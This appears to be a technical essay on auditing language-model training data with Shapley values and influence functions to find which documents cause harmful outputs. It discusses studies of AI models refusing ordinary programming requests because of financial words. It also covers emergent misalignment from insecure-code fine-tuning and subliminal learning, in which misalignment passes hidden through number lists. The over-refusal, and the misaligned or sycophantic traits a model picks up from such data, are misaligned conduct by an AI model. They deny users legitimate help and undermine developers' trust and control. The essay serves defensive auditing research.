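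Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and trained again. On all four datasets, Concept Influence changed the model's evil score more reliably than standard influence functions did. With insecure code, the score was about 1 out of 100 after training on all the data and about 10 after training only on the most influential examples. A label that marks half the dataset as bad would not distinguish the more influential bad examples from the rest.

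A much simpler method measures only how strongly each example activates the "evil" direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes. It worked well when the harmful training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

Kowal and colleagues also tested these methods on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations in which about 2% to 3% are toxic and none were planted. Fine-tuning on all of its English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simple method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This test is closer to what a developer would do with a real dataset, although the harm was slight to begin with.

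With real data, there is usually no list of the responsible documents to check an attribution against. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) point out that a generated text may combine facts and style from many sources without matching any one of them. They therefore tested their method by removing the documents it ranked highest and retraining a small model from scratch. This raised the model's loss on the generated text more than removing documents chosen by three other methods did, but the test covered only four texts. The OLMo 3 experiment described earlier, which also removed the highest-ranked documents, produced results much less favourable to attribution.

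## Which estimation errors would make an audit blame the wrong data?

Systematic errors are the most likely to mislead an auditor. They occur when utilities omit part of a document's effect, when groups mix harmful and harmless text, or when corrections assign blame to sources according to their size. Using more models reduces random errors, but those that remain can still hide the few documents that matter or reverse the sign of a value. Most of these systematic and random errors barely change the average error that researchers usually report.

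### Utilities that are slightly wrong

Sun and colleagues support AFDS, their version that trains subset models only briefly, with a theorem that if every utility is off by less than $\epsilon$, no Shapley value is off by more than $2\epsilon$. The factor is two because a marginal contribution is the difference between two utilities, and one can be too high while the other is too low.

The theorem is correct, but its error bound is too loose to be of much use when there are many documents. In the earlier case of a million documents, the average value is 0.0000004. If the utilities are accurate to within 0.01, the theorem allows an error of 0.02 in each value, which is 50,000 times the average. The theorem also compares the exact Shapley values of two utility functions, so it does not cover the explainer's errors in predicting those values. Sun and colleagues do not report how large $\epsilon$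 was for their briefly trained models.

The worst case cannot happen to every document at once, because the same errors raise some values and lower others. Averaging over random orders shows that, for large $n$, the mean absolute error over all documents is at most about $2.5\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$. If the errors are random and independent across subsets, they almost cancel, and a value calculated from all the subsets is typically off by only about $2\epsilon/n$, where $\epsilon$ is now the standard deviation of the errors.

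| Errors of 0.01 in the utilities | Error in a value | Relative to the average value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case for one document | 0.02 | 50,000 times |
| Worst case, averaged over all documents | 0.000025 | about 60 times |
| Random and independent for each subset | 0.00000002 | one twentieth |

The last row assumes a model for every subset. With fewer models, random errors are much larger, as the earlier calculation for seed variation showed.

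Stopping training early causes a systematic error. Suppose documents P and Q each add 0.20 to the probability of a harmful answer in a fully trained model, whatever else is in the training set. After ten epochs, the model has learned P's blunt wording but not Q's wording, which takes longer to learn. AFDS would then assign 0.20 to P and 0 to Q. An auditor would delete P, keep Q and expect the harm to disappear, but half of it would remain. Training the explainer on more subsets would make its estimates of these wrong values more precise without correcting them.

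Early stopping can even reverse the sign of an example's estimated influence. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network learned to separate animals from plants, the dog example improved its predictions for a sparrow. Later, while it learned to separate mammals from birds, the same example made those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog confirmed the pattern. The researchers also found sudden changes of influence in language models, but they used retraining to check the reversal only in the small network.

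An audit can blame the wrong data when the estimation error depends on which documents are in the subset. An error that is the same for every subset cancels in every marginal contribution. To check for this dependence, a developer could train a few dozen subsets both briefly and fully, using two seeds for each. The differences between seeds show how much of the gap between brief and full training is random. If the rest of the gap is larger for subsets that contain a particular source, the explainer's estimate for that source will be wrong.

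### One value for a whole group

The second theorem concerns GFDS+, which divides each group's value evenly among its members. Let $\phi_j$ be the true value of document $j$ in group $G$, and $\phi_j^+$ the value that GFDS+ gives it. If no two documents in the group differ in value by more than $\epsilon$, then

$$|\phi_j^+-\phi_j|\le\Big(1-\frac{1}{|G|}\Big)\epsilon$$

provided that the groups do not interact, meaning that a group's documents add the same amount whichever documents from other groups are present.

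This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Without interaction, a group's value is the sum of its members' values, so GFDS+ gives each member the group's average. The theorem then reduces to the fact that an average is close to the values being averaged if those values are close together. The no-interaction condition also makes the Shapley calculation unnecessary, because the proof shows that each group's value is then $v(G)-v(\emptyset)$, which takes one trained model per group.

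Suppose one document in a group of 10,000 causes a rise of 0.40 and the other 9,999 are harmless. GFDS+ gives every document a value of 0.00004. The harmful document's value is therefore too low by 0.39996, the largest error the theorem allows when $\epsilon$ is 0.40. An auditor looking for individual documents with high values would find none, and deleting the whole group would remove 9,999 harmless documents.

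Interaction between groups causes a different mistake. Suppose a website supplied one copy of a harmful document and a vendor supplied 99, and any single copy is enough to cause the full rise of 0.40. Treating each copy as a player gives the website 0.004 and the vendor 0.396, while treating each supplier as a player gives them 0.20 each. Both divisions are legitimate, but GFDS+ uses the second to approximate the first, which makes the website's share of the blame fifty times larger.

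If a single document is responsible, splitting its group at random and valuing the two halves separately would reveal this, because one half would get 0.40 and the other nothing. About 14 rounds of splitting would isolate the document, though each round needs new models. If the group contains several harmful documents, the halves may get matching values by chance, so one split is not enough to show that the members are alike.

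### Blame that follows the number of documents

Additive normalisation gives every document an equal share of any gap between the sum of the predictions and the correct total. This leaves the ranking of documents unchanged, but it can completely change how the blame divides between sources.

Suppose a vendor supplied 100 documents and a web crawl supplied 900. The explainer ranks the documents correctly, but each prediction is only a quarter of the true value:

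| Source | Documents | True total | Predicted total | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 100 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Web crawl | 900 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The crawl has 90% of the documents, so normalisation assigns it 90% of the missing blame. This reduces the vendor's share from 90% to 30%, and an auditor would hold the wrong supplier responsible. If the values are equal within each source, normalisation still reduces the sum of squared errors over all documents from 0.00073 to 0.00064. It never increases that sum, but it can increase the error in a source's total.

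Multiplying every prediction by four would give the right answer here, but it would be a poor general rule because positive and negative values can nearly cancel. For example, predictions of 0.30 and −0.20 also sum to 0.10, and multiplying them by four would give 1.20 and −0.80.

A large gap before normalisation is a useful warning for an explainer trained by ordinary regression on noisy estimates, but it is uninformative for Fast-DataShapley. Fast-DataShapley normalises the predictions at every training step, so adding the same amount to all the network's raw outputs doesn't change the loss, and training doesn't constrain their sum.

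Fast-DataShapley can still blame sources according to their size if it has learned too little about how documents differ. With 250 subset models for these 1,000 documents, about a quarter of the minimum, its totals would on average be almost exactly those in the last column if the documents contribute independently, the explainer has a separate output for each one, and its last layer starts at zero.

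An auditor can compare each source's share of the blame with its share of the documents. If the two are close for many unrelated queries, the explainer may be doing little more than counting documents. In this example, training one model on only the vendor's documents and another on only the crawl's would settle the question, because the rises would be 0.36 and 0.04.

### Small average errors that hide large ones

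Suppose forty documents out of a million each have a value of 0.01 and the rest have a value of zero. An explainer that assigns 0.0000004 to every document has a mean squared error of only 0.000000004, but it identifies none of the responsible documents.

A high rank correlation can hide the same failure. If an explainer ranks 10,000 documents with the ten most harmful at the bottom and the other 9,990 in perfect order, its rank correlation with the true values is still 0.994, because ten documents are only a thousandth of the list. An auditor starting from the top would have to read 9,990 documents before reaching any of the ten.

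Pearson correlation, the main kind Covert and colleagues reported for data valuation, has the opposite weakness. A few extreme values can dominate it, so an explainer that got one very large value right could score well even if it got the next hundred wrong.

The linear datamodelling score has a limitation similar to that of rank correlation, because it sums predicted values over large random subsets. *LoRIF* (2026) compares it with the tail-patch score, which tests only the highest-ranked examples for a query. This score is computed by training the finished model on those examples for one extra step and measuring how much more probable the query's output becomes. The two scores agreed closely across attribution methods, except for one that compares hidden states.

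The tail-patch score is convenient because it requires no retraining. However, it measures how further training on the documents changes the finished model, whereas an auditor usually wants to know what the model would be like without them. A method that identifies the top few documents correctly may also be less accurate further down the list. In the tests in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the accuracy of some methods fell sharply as the list got longer.

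An average over queries can be just as misleading. *Selective Explanations* measured the errors of amortised explainers that predict Shapley values for input features. In recognising toxic text, the mean squared error was 0.032 overall but below 0.007 for the half of the inputs that looked most reliable. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 0.057, about eight times as much. The contrast was weaker in predicting which news articles people would share, where the two figures were 0.025 and 0.039.

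The paper used two methods to find the unreliable cases. One trained the explainer 20 times with different seeds and measured how much the predictions disagreed. The other trained a separate network to predict the explainer's error. Both worked, and on the two text datasets the error-predicting network was almost as good as knowing the true errors. Adding Monte Carlo estimates in the unreliable cases improved the worst explanations.

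Training several explainers would be practical in an audit, because they can all use the same subset models. But they would also share any systematic error in the utilities, so they could agree and still be wrong. If every explainer's last layer started at zero, they could also agree on values that the subset models do not determine.

### Documents blamed for harm they prevented

A sign error can cause an audit to blame data that makes the model safer. If a document that teaches refusal gets a positive estimate, the audit flags it as a suspected cause of harmful outputs, and deleting it makes the model more harmful.

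Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 100 refusals with a value of −0.002 each, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.002. About 16 of the refusals will get positive estimates. If the auditor deletes these along with 100 documents that each added 0.0002, and the contributions simply add up, deleting the documents removes 0.02 of harm, but deleting the refusals adds 0.032.

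Systematic errors can have the same effect. In the example with the vendor and the crawl, normalisation added 0.0003 to every document's value, which would turn a prediction of −0.0001 into 0.0002. Values based on briefly trained models could also have the wrong sign if a document's effect reverses later in training.

A Shapley value can also change sign between datasets without any estimation error, so even exact values could have changed sign in the tests by Wang and colleagues. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) gives a way to separate the variation due to the data from the error due to using a limited number of random orders. An auditor of one finished model is concerned with the error, but one who wants to know whether similar documents would be harmful in the next training set also has to consider the variation.

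Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found that the signs of influence-function scores were poor predictors of what happened in real training runs. In one experiment on the language model OLMo2-7B, they doubled the weight of the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen safety refusals most. The model's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark on which higher is better, fell from 0.841 to 0.816. When they doubled the weight of the examples predicted to weaken refusals most, the score rose to 0.863. Both changes were the opposite of what the influence scores predicted, but some of this may be noise, since doubling the weight of random examples also raised the HarmBench score, to 0.853.

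An auditor can check the signs of estimated Shapley values by removing a group of documents with high positive values in one training run and a group with strongly negative values in another. If the signs are right, the harm should fall in the first run and rise in the second. The same test would work for influence functions.

### Intervals for the highest-ranked documents

An explainer predicts one number per document, with no measure of its precision. A usable error statement would start with an interval for each document the auditor intends to act on.

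Permutation sampling provides these intervals with almost no extra computation. Each random order gives an independent estimate of a document's value, so the standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the square root of the number of orders. *The Explanation Game* (2019) uses the same principle for feature attributions and notes that it takes less computation than the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data.

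In the earlier example of the near-duplicates A and B, A gets 0.40 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation is 0.20. After 100 orders the standard error is 0.02, and a 95% interval extends about 0.04 on either side of the estimate.

This interval assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a number of orders that is sufficient without that assumption:

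$$m\ge\frac{r^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $r$ is the range of the document's marginal contributions, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. For A, $r$ is 0.40, so allowing a 5% chance that the error exceeds 0.04 requires 185 orders, nearly twice as many.

Both calculations apply to a document chosen in advance, but an auditor chooses documents because their estimates are high. Even if none of a million documents had any effect, about 25,000 would have 95% intervals entirely above zero. The auditor should therefore re-estimate the effects of the shortlisted documents, using models that were not used to choose them.

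An auditor needs a confidence interval for the difference between two documents' values to claim that one is more harmful than the other. *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (2020) derives a test for such differences between the Shapley values of variables in a regression. Combining two separate intervals can be misleading because the errors in the two values are correlated. In the example, A gets 0.40 if and only if B gets nothing. After 100 orders, the standard error of the difference is 0.04, not the 0.028 that independent errors would give.

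Intervals for least-squares estimates need more care because most of these estimates are biased. Witter and colleagues propose an unbiased estimator that avoids this problem.

An explainer's prediction is not an average of independent estimates, so it has no standard error of this kind. Conformal prediction is an alternative that sets the width of an interval from results on held-out cases. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) applies it to input features. The method finds the range that contains most of a feature's Shapley values on held-out inputs, and guarantees that the value for a new input will fall within that range with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An auditor could apply the same method to an explainer's errors by comparing the explainer's predictions with accurate values for some held-out documents and queries.

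However, the guarantee would hold only on average, and only for cases like the held-out ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are harmful. If the intervals contain the true values of all 950 harmless documents and none of the harmful ones, their coverage is still 95%.

None of these intervals accounts for systematic error in the utilities. In the early-stopping example, more samples would narrow document Q's interval around zero, although its true value is 0.20.

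### Accurate values for a small sample

Measuring an explainer's errors requires the exact Shapley values of at least some documents. For a training set of twelve documents, computing them takes 4,096 models, one for each subset. A test this small is enough to check that the software works, but it shows little about accuracy on a large dataset.

For real training sets, a long run of random sampling is the practical substitute, as in the tabular experiments of Covert and colleagues. For the audit, a sample of documents that combines the highest-ranked ones, some known refusals and a random selection from the rest of the list would be better than a purely random sample. If forty documents in a million are responsible for the harm, a random sample of 250 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. The auditor should report the errors for each group separately.

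### Removing documents and retraining

Even accurate Shapley values describe only the game that the utilities define, so an error statement should also include an experiment on the model. The auditor removes the highest-ranked documents, retrains, and measures whether the harmful output becomes less likely. Shapley values do not predict the effect of a deletion, so this experiment cannot confirm the values themselves, but it can show whether the ranking is better than chance.

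Removing single documents is rarely informative. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the effects of single examples in reinforcement learning as extremely small relative to the noise, and also tests removing whole groups. Suppose an auditor expects a deletion to lower the probability of the harmful output by 0.01, and that probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds. The auditor would need eight runs with the documents and eight without for the expected drop to be twice its standard error.

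The experiment also needs a control in which the auditor removes the same number of random documents. Luo and colleagues included such controls and kept the order of the training data fixed. In their OLMo2-7B experiment, the HarmBench score fell from 0.841 to 0.825 whether they deleted the examples expected to weaken refusals most or those expected to strengthen them most. Deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. An auditor who ran only one of the targeted deletions might have attributed the drop to the chosen documents.

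Examples can be important even if they fail a deletion test. Luo and colleagues also kept the prompts but replaced the replies with ones that discouraged refusal. When they did this to the examples predicted to strengthen refusals most, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. The influence scores had therefore found examples with unusual potential to change the model. Deletion is still the more relevant test for an audit, because auditors want to know what the original text did.

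Noise between training runs can also make a good attribution method look poor. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show by how much. Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets, and let $R$ be the number of seeds that the tester averages for each subset. Then

$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

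They estimated $\lambda$ for three combinations of model and data. The table applies the formula to a method whose true correlation is 0.60:

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Measured with one seed | Measured with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| BERT, question-answering data (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

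Testing more subsets does not remove this effect. But with two seeds per subset, Vary and colleagues could estimate the noise from the differences between seeds, correct for it, and reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. The values of $\lambda$ are medians over many ordinary queries, so an auditor would need to measure the noise again for the harmful output.

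## When would an explainer fail on the very data an audit is looking for?

An explainer is accurate on queries and documents like those in its training data. Audits usually concern behaviour that is rare, new or surprising, and therefore scarce in that data. Training does little to correct errors on such behaviour. If one training query in 10,000 concerns a certain kind of harm, an explainer can get every such query wrong and its average error will hardly change.

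Whether an explainer fails also depends on what it takes as input. Fast-DataShapley's explainer does not take the training examples as input, so harmful examples need not look different from harmless ones. An explainer for a language model has to score each document from its text, and it can separate a harmful document from a harmless one only if their texts differ in a way that mattered during the explainer's training.

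### What AirRep and Influcoder lose on unfamiliar text

AirRep's training, which included no harmful conversations, made its encoder slightly worse at telling safe text from unsafe, but better at telling apart other kinds of text. Sun and colleagues, who built AirRep, counted how often the top-ranked training example had the same label as the query. Training raised this share from 50.6% to 86.4% on FLAN, where the label is the type of task, and from 76.6% to 88.2% on Tulu, where it is the dataset an example came from. On SafeRLHF, where the label is safe or unsafe, the share fell from 90.6% to 87.2%.

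The fall is small. All the SafeRLHF percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test queries, so the difference may be only 17 queries. The fall may also reflect real influence, because the same training greatly raised AirRep's linear datamodelling score on SafeRLHF. A safe reply on the same topic could have more influence on an unsafe reply than an unsafe reply on another topic. Still, an auditor who wants a list of unsafe documents would do better with the untrained encoder, and could not tell this from the higher score.

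*Influcoder* reports that its encoder performs significantly worse on data unlike its training data, and recommends LESS or LoGra for audits that must handle arbitrary sources. Those methods compute gradients from the target model for every document, so they don't rely on an encoder that was trained on particular data. The paper also leaves open whether a small encoder can imitate influence in a much larger model.

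### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the harmful behaviour can look nothing like the data that caused it. Betley and co-authors discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. In a control that presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two versions have nearly identical tokens. An explainer that represents a document mainly by its subject would give both nearly the same score. The framing is visible in the text, but the explainer can only use it to distinguish the two versions if it has learned that framing matters.

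Another reason topic is a poor guide here is that the misalignment spreads more strongly to prompts that share the fine-tuning data's task than to those that share its domain, as *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found. Training on bad medical advice would affect a model's advice about money more than, for example, its summaries of medical articles. AirRep might handle this better than a topic search, since training greatly improved its grouping by task, but nobody seems to have tested this.

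Some of the cause may lie outside the fine-tuning set. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the model's hidden states that exists before fine-tuning. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning produced rates of up to 45.4%. The pretraining documents that taught the model this persona may look nothing like insecure code. An audit of only the fine-tuning data would not include them.

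Paulo and colleagues provide the most careful test of attribution on this problem. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and put 44 questions to the result. Another model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with twelve runs for each way of choosing what to remove:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
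|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to Wildguard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to Wildguard | about 47% |

Every example was bad advice, so a classifier that judges the text had little basis for telling them apart. Influence scores from the model's gradients did differ from one example to another, but removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model.

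In a second experiment, half of the examples were good advice. Wildguard rated a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time, while the influence scores ranked the bad one higher only 91.7% of the time. Yet filtering by influence reduced misalignment at least as well as filtering by Wildguard. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the bad examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence. These ratings correlated only moderately with influence and worked less well as a filter, so the visible qualities they tried explain only part of an example's effect.

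The influential examples also differed between models. The rank correlation between two training runs of the same model's scores was 0.75 to 0.85, but between different models it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. An encoder that reads only the text gives the same scores for every model, so a developer would have to train a new one for each model they audit. Proxy models are also riskier here than the evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggested.

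These were gradient methods, not learned explainers, but Influcoder learns to imitate gradient scores, so it might pick up some of the same differences if its training data came from the target model and from similar advice. Kowal and colleagues' fast hidden-state method failed on maths mistakes, which suggests that Influcoder would struggle with a new domain. They advise auditors to use gradient methods when the fine-tuning data and the harmful behaviour come from very different domains, and to keep the faster methods for when the domains are close.

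### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is harder still, because even a careful reader finds no sign of the trait in the training text. In the standard experiment (Cloud et al., 2025), a researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls and has it write lists of random numbers. The researcher filters out anything connected with owls and fine-tunes a "student" model on the lists. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal far more often. Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student this way. The effect normally requires both models to start from the same base model.

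It is unclear how common this is in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. *subliminal learning happens at every rank* also found it with larger sets of added parameters and with full fine-tuning, provided there was much more data.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a simple text classifier was barely better than guessing at distinguishing a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Its area under the curve was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. If that gap is real and the scores are roughly normal, the average score over 1,000 lists would distinguish a biased set from an ordinary one about 99% of the time. The evidence may therefore be strong for a whole source even when it is negligible for each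 document. But the classifier used labelled examples from both teachers, which an auditor would not normally have.

Another experiment supports looking at whole sources. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw from the frequencies of the teacher's first numbers. In one run, this kept about 92% of the transfer, with an interval of 73% to 110%. The cause there was a slight shift in frequencies across the whole dataset. If 30,000 interchangeable lists together raised the student's preference by 0.60, each would have a Shapley value of 0.00002, and ranking single lists would be meaningless.

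Text encoders have a further handicap. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report that earlier studies found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the hidden signal, though the result with redrawn numbers shows that order does not always matter. AirRep starts from an encoder that learned to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. That is useful for search, but it discards the differences between an original that transmits the trait and a paraphrase that does not.

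Hadley and Gultepe also ran the closest thing to an attribution test on subliminal data. They fed number lists to the original model, before any fine-tuning, and looked for the teacher's favourite animal in the model's hidden states and in the gradients of its loss with respect to those states. They found no trace of it in the hidden states. The gradients contained a partial trace, clearer in Gemma than in Llama, when they had biased the teacher by adding a vector to its hidden states, but nothing useful when they had biased it with a prompt. Finding even the partial trace required a list of candidate animals to check.

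Gradient-based attribution could still work. Influence functions use gradients with respect to all the trained parameters, which contain more information than an average gradient at one layer. Cloud and co-authors also proved that a small enough training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. An influence function with a query about favourite animals might therefore detect the lists, though no one seems to have published such a test.

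Methods that model the effects of subsets do not depend on similarity between texts. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 1,000 random subsets of the training data. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment, computed from the model's hidden states, that helps the model predict the subset's text. It then measures how each adjustment changes the loss on the query and looks for a few documents that would explain the changes. This assumes that only a few documents matter, which is false for subliminal data. The adjustments might also miss the trait. Hadley and Gultepe trained a single vector on lists from a prompted teacher, and it did not reproduce the teacher's preference, although full LoRA training on the same lists did.

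Retraining on whole sources would work in the standard experiment. If the teacher's lists are one player in the game, only models trained on them prefer owls, so the Shapley value is right whatever the lists look like. However, the models trained on each subset must share the teacher's base model. A small proxy from another family would probably not acquire the trait, and the audit would then wrongly clear the source responsible.

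Some hidden effects don't have this restriction. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected 25,000 preference pairs from an ordinary collection of 740,000. Training on the selected pairs made models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on random ones, and the effect carried over to different models.

### Evidence that would change this picture

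A content-based explainer could learn to find causes that don't resemble their effects if its training included enough of them. A convincing test would use matched documents. For misaligned answers, the explainer should give insecure code a high value and the same code in a security course a value near zero. For subliminal learning, the explainer could train on lists from a dozen teachers, each with a different trait, and the test would be whether it can tell a new teacher's lists from the unbiased model's.

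In both tests, the developer would need to keep one kind of harm entirely out of the explainer's training data, then remove the documents it ranks highest and retrain the target model. However well the explainer scored on ordinary queries, it would pass only if this reduced the harm more than removing random documents did.

### Documents that only share the query's wording

An explainer can also make the opposite mistake and score documents highly only because they share the query's topic or wording. For most queries, the influential documents are on the same topic, so an explainer trained on ordinary queries learns to give similar documents high scores. If an auditor asks about a reply that explains how to swindle an elderly relative, the explainer may rank consumer-protection leaflets and refusals to help with fraud highest. Deleting these would not remove the cause and might make the model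 worse.

Gradient methods also have this tendency, so an explainer that imitates them will inherit it. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which keyword search did about as well as influence methods at finding the source documents for a fact, and in which the most influential examples shared many words with the query.

An auditor cannot discount shared wording, though, because it is sometimes the real cause. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned accidental patterns from their fine-tuning data. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher". The researchers traced such failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to features of the prompts in particular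 datasets. They then changed the data and retrained to check that these features were the cause.

A better-chosen query can remove much of the irrelevant overlap. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and had a judge score them. They then combined the gradients of the answers as

$$g=\sum_{c}(s_c-\bar s)\,\nabla\log p(c)$$

where $s_c$ is the score of answer $c$ and $\bar s$ is the average score for that question. Anything that all the answers have in common, such as their topic or the fact that they give advice, largely cancels.

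The same correction works for Shapley values because they are linear in the utility. The utility can be the log-probability of a harmful reply minus that of a harmless reply to the same prompt. For a question about a pan of burning oil, the harmful reply might recommend water and the harmless one a lid. A cooking document that adds 0.3 to the log-probability of both replies then has a value of zero, while a document that recommends water still has a positive value. An explainer can predict the values for each reply separately and subtract them.

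Attribution scores are also open to manipulation by anyone with an interest in the result.

### Training on harmful queries

The simplest remedy is to include harmful queries in the explainer's training data. Influcoder did this for its toxicity tests, where it nearly matched LESS, and set-up took four to six minutes for each pool. A Shapley explainer would need no new subset models if the developer had saved the old ones.

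This helps only with harms that somebody has thought of. For traits passed on by a teacher model, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, offer a way to find out what the trait is. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the auditor fine-tunes the same base model on each. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average change in the parameters and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the changes across datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is then

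$$\hat u=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert \Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

The idea is that a hidden trait affects every dataset in much the same way, while useful skills vary with the task. Suppose that, on average, the trait contributes 1 unit to each change, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and coding skill contributes 5 units, with a standard deviation of 5. Coding's average contribution is five times the trait's, but dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.2 for coding, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

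Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences with seven new tasks. When they strongly amplified the direction, the model's answers to unrelated prompts mentioned the animal, which gives an auditor a query to start from. The formula returns a direction even when there is no trait, so the auditor has to check what amplifying it does. The method also needs several varied datasets from one teacher, and it identifies the trait but does not rank the documents.

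### Planting known examples

A developer can measure an explainer's recall by adding known harmful examples to a copy of the fine-tuning data, training a model on that copy, and counting how many of the added examples the explainer finds. For a result like DABUF's 53 out of 66, the 95% interval for recall is roughly 69% to 88%.

That figure applies only to harm like the planted examples. Testing on openly toxic conversations doesn't measure how well the explainer finds insecure code or number lists, so the planted examples should include some whose text looks harmless. The explainer must not have trained on examples of the same kind as the planted ones. The developer should also retrain the model without the planted examples to confirm that they cause the behaviour, since an explainer is right to give low scores to examples that don't.

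Recall should not be the only measure either, as Wildguard's results with mixed career advice show.

### Flagging queries and shortlisting documents

An explainer could flag a query that is far from its training queries, for example by embedding distance, and pass it to a slower method. Disagreement between explainers trained with different seeds could also flag a query. These checks would probably catch a new kind of harmful request, but would be unlikely to catch subliminal learning, where "What is your favourite animal?" is an ordinary question and only its connection to the number lists is strange.

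The other possibility is to use the explainer only to make a shortlist, then re-examine it with a more accurate method. With the target model in *Influcoder*'s toxicity tests, the encoder took about 126 seconds to process 10,000 conversations and LESS took about 80 minutes. At those rates, LESS would take about 133 hours to process a million documents. Using the encoder to choose 10,000 of them and LESS to rank those would take under five hours.

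The slower second method cannot recover culprits that the explainer left off the shortlist. To estimate how many were missed, the auditor can run the slower method on a random sample of the remaining documents. If 1,000 culprits are among the 990,000 documents not on the list, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. If there are only forty, the sample has a two-in-three chance of containing none. The sample is useful only if the slower method can identify a culprit. For lists from a prompted teacher, that may require retraining with and without the whole source.

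## Would exact Shapley values answer the auditor's question?

If an explainer made no errors, an auditor would have the exact Shapley value of every document. These values would be a reasonable way to divide responsibility for a harmful output among data sources, but a poor guide to which documents to delete. They would not show whether a model trained on the cleaned dataset would be safe, and they would depend on how the auditor chose to measure the harm.

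### Three measures of the same harm

The utility could be the probability of the exact reply that prompted the audit. Alternatively, the auditor could sample many replies from each model and have a judge, usually another language model, rate how harmful they are. Another option is the margin between complying and refusing:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})}$$

The judge in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) scores each reply from 1 to 5. A refusal or a useless answer scores 1, and full, specific and correct instructions score 5.

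These measures can rank the same documents differently. Suppose that, before training on three documents, a model responds to a dangerous question with a refusal 60% of the time, a vague and useless answer 20% of the time, and full instructions 20% of the time. The documents then change its replies as follows:

- A teaches one particular wording of the instructions, which replaces other wordings in 10% of all replies.
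- B turns vague answers into full instructions in 15% of all replies.
- C turns refusals into vague answers in 30% of all replies.

Each document has the same effect whatever else is in the training set, so its Shapley value is simply that effect:

| Document | Probability of the exact reply | Average judge score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

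Each measure assigns all the blame to a different document. An auditor who started from the exact reply would delete A, and the model would then give the same instructions just as often in other words. The exact reply is only one of many the model could give. Jiao and colleagues avoided using models' own replies as queries partly because different models answer the same prompt differently, which can make attribution unstable.

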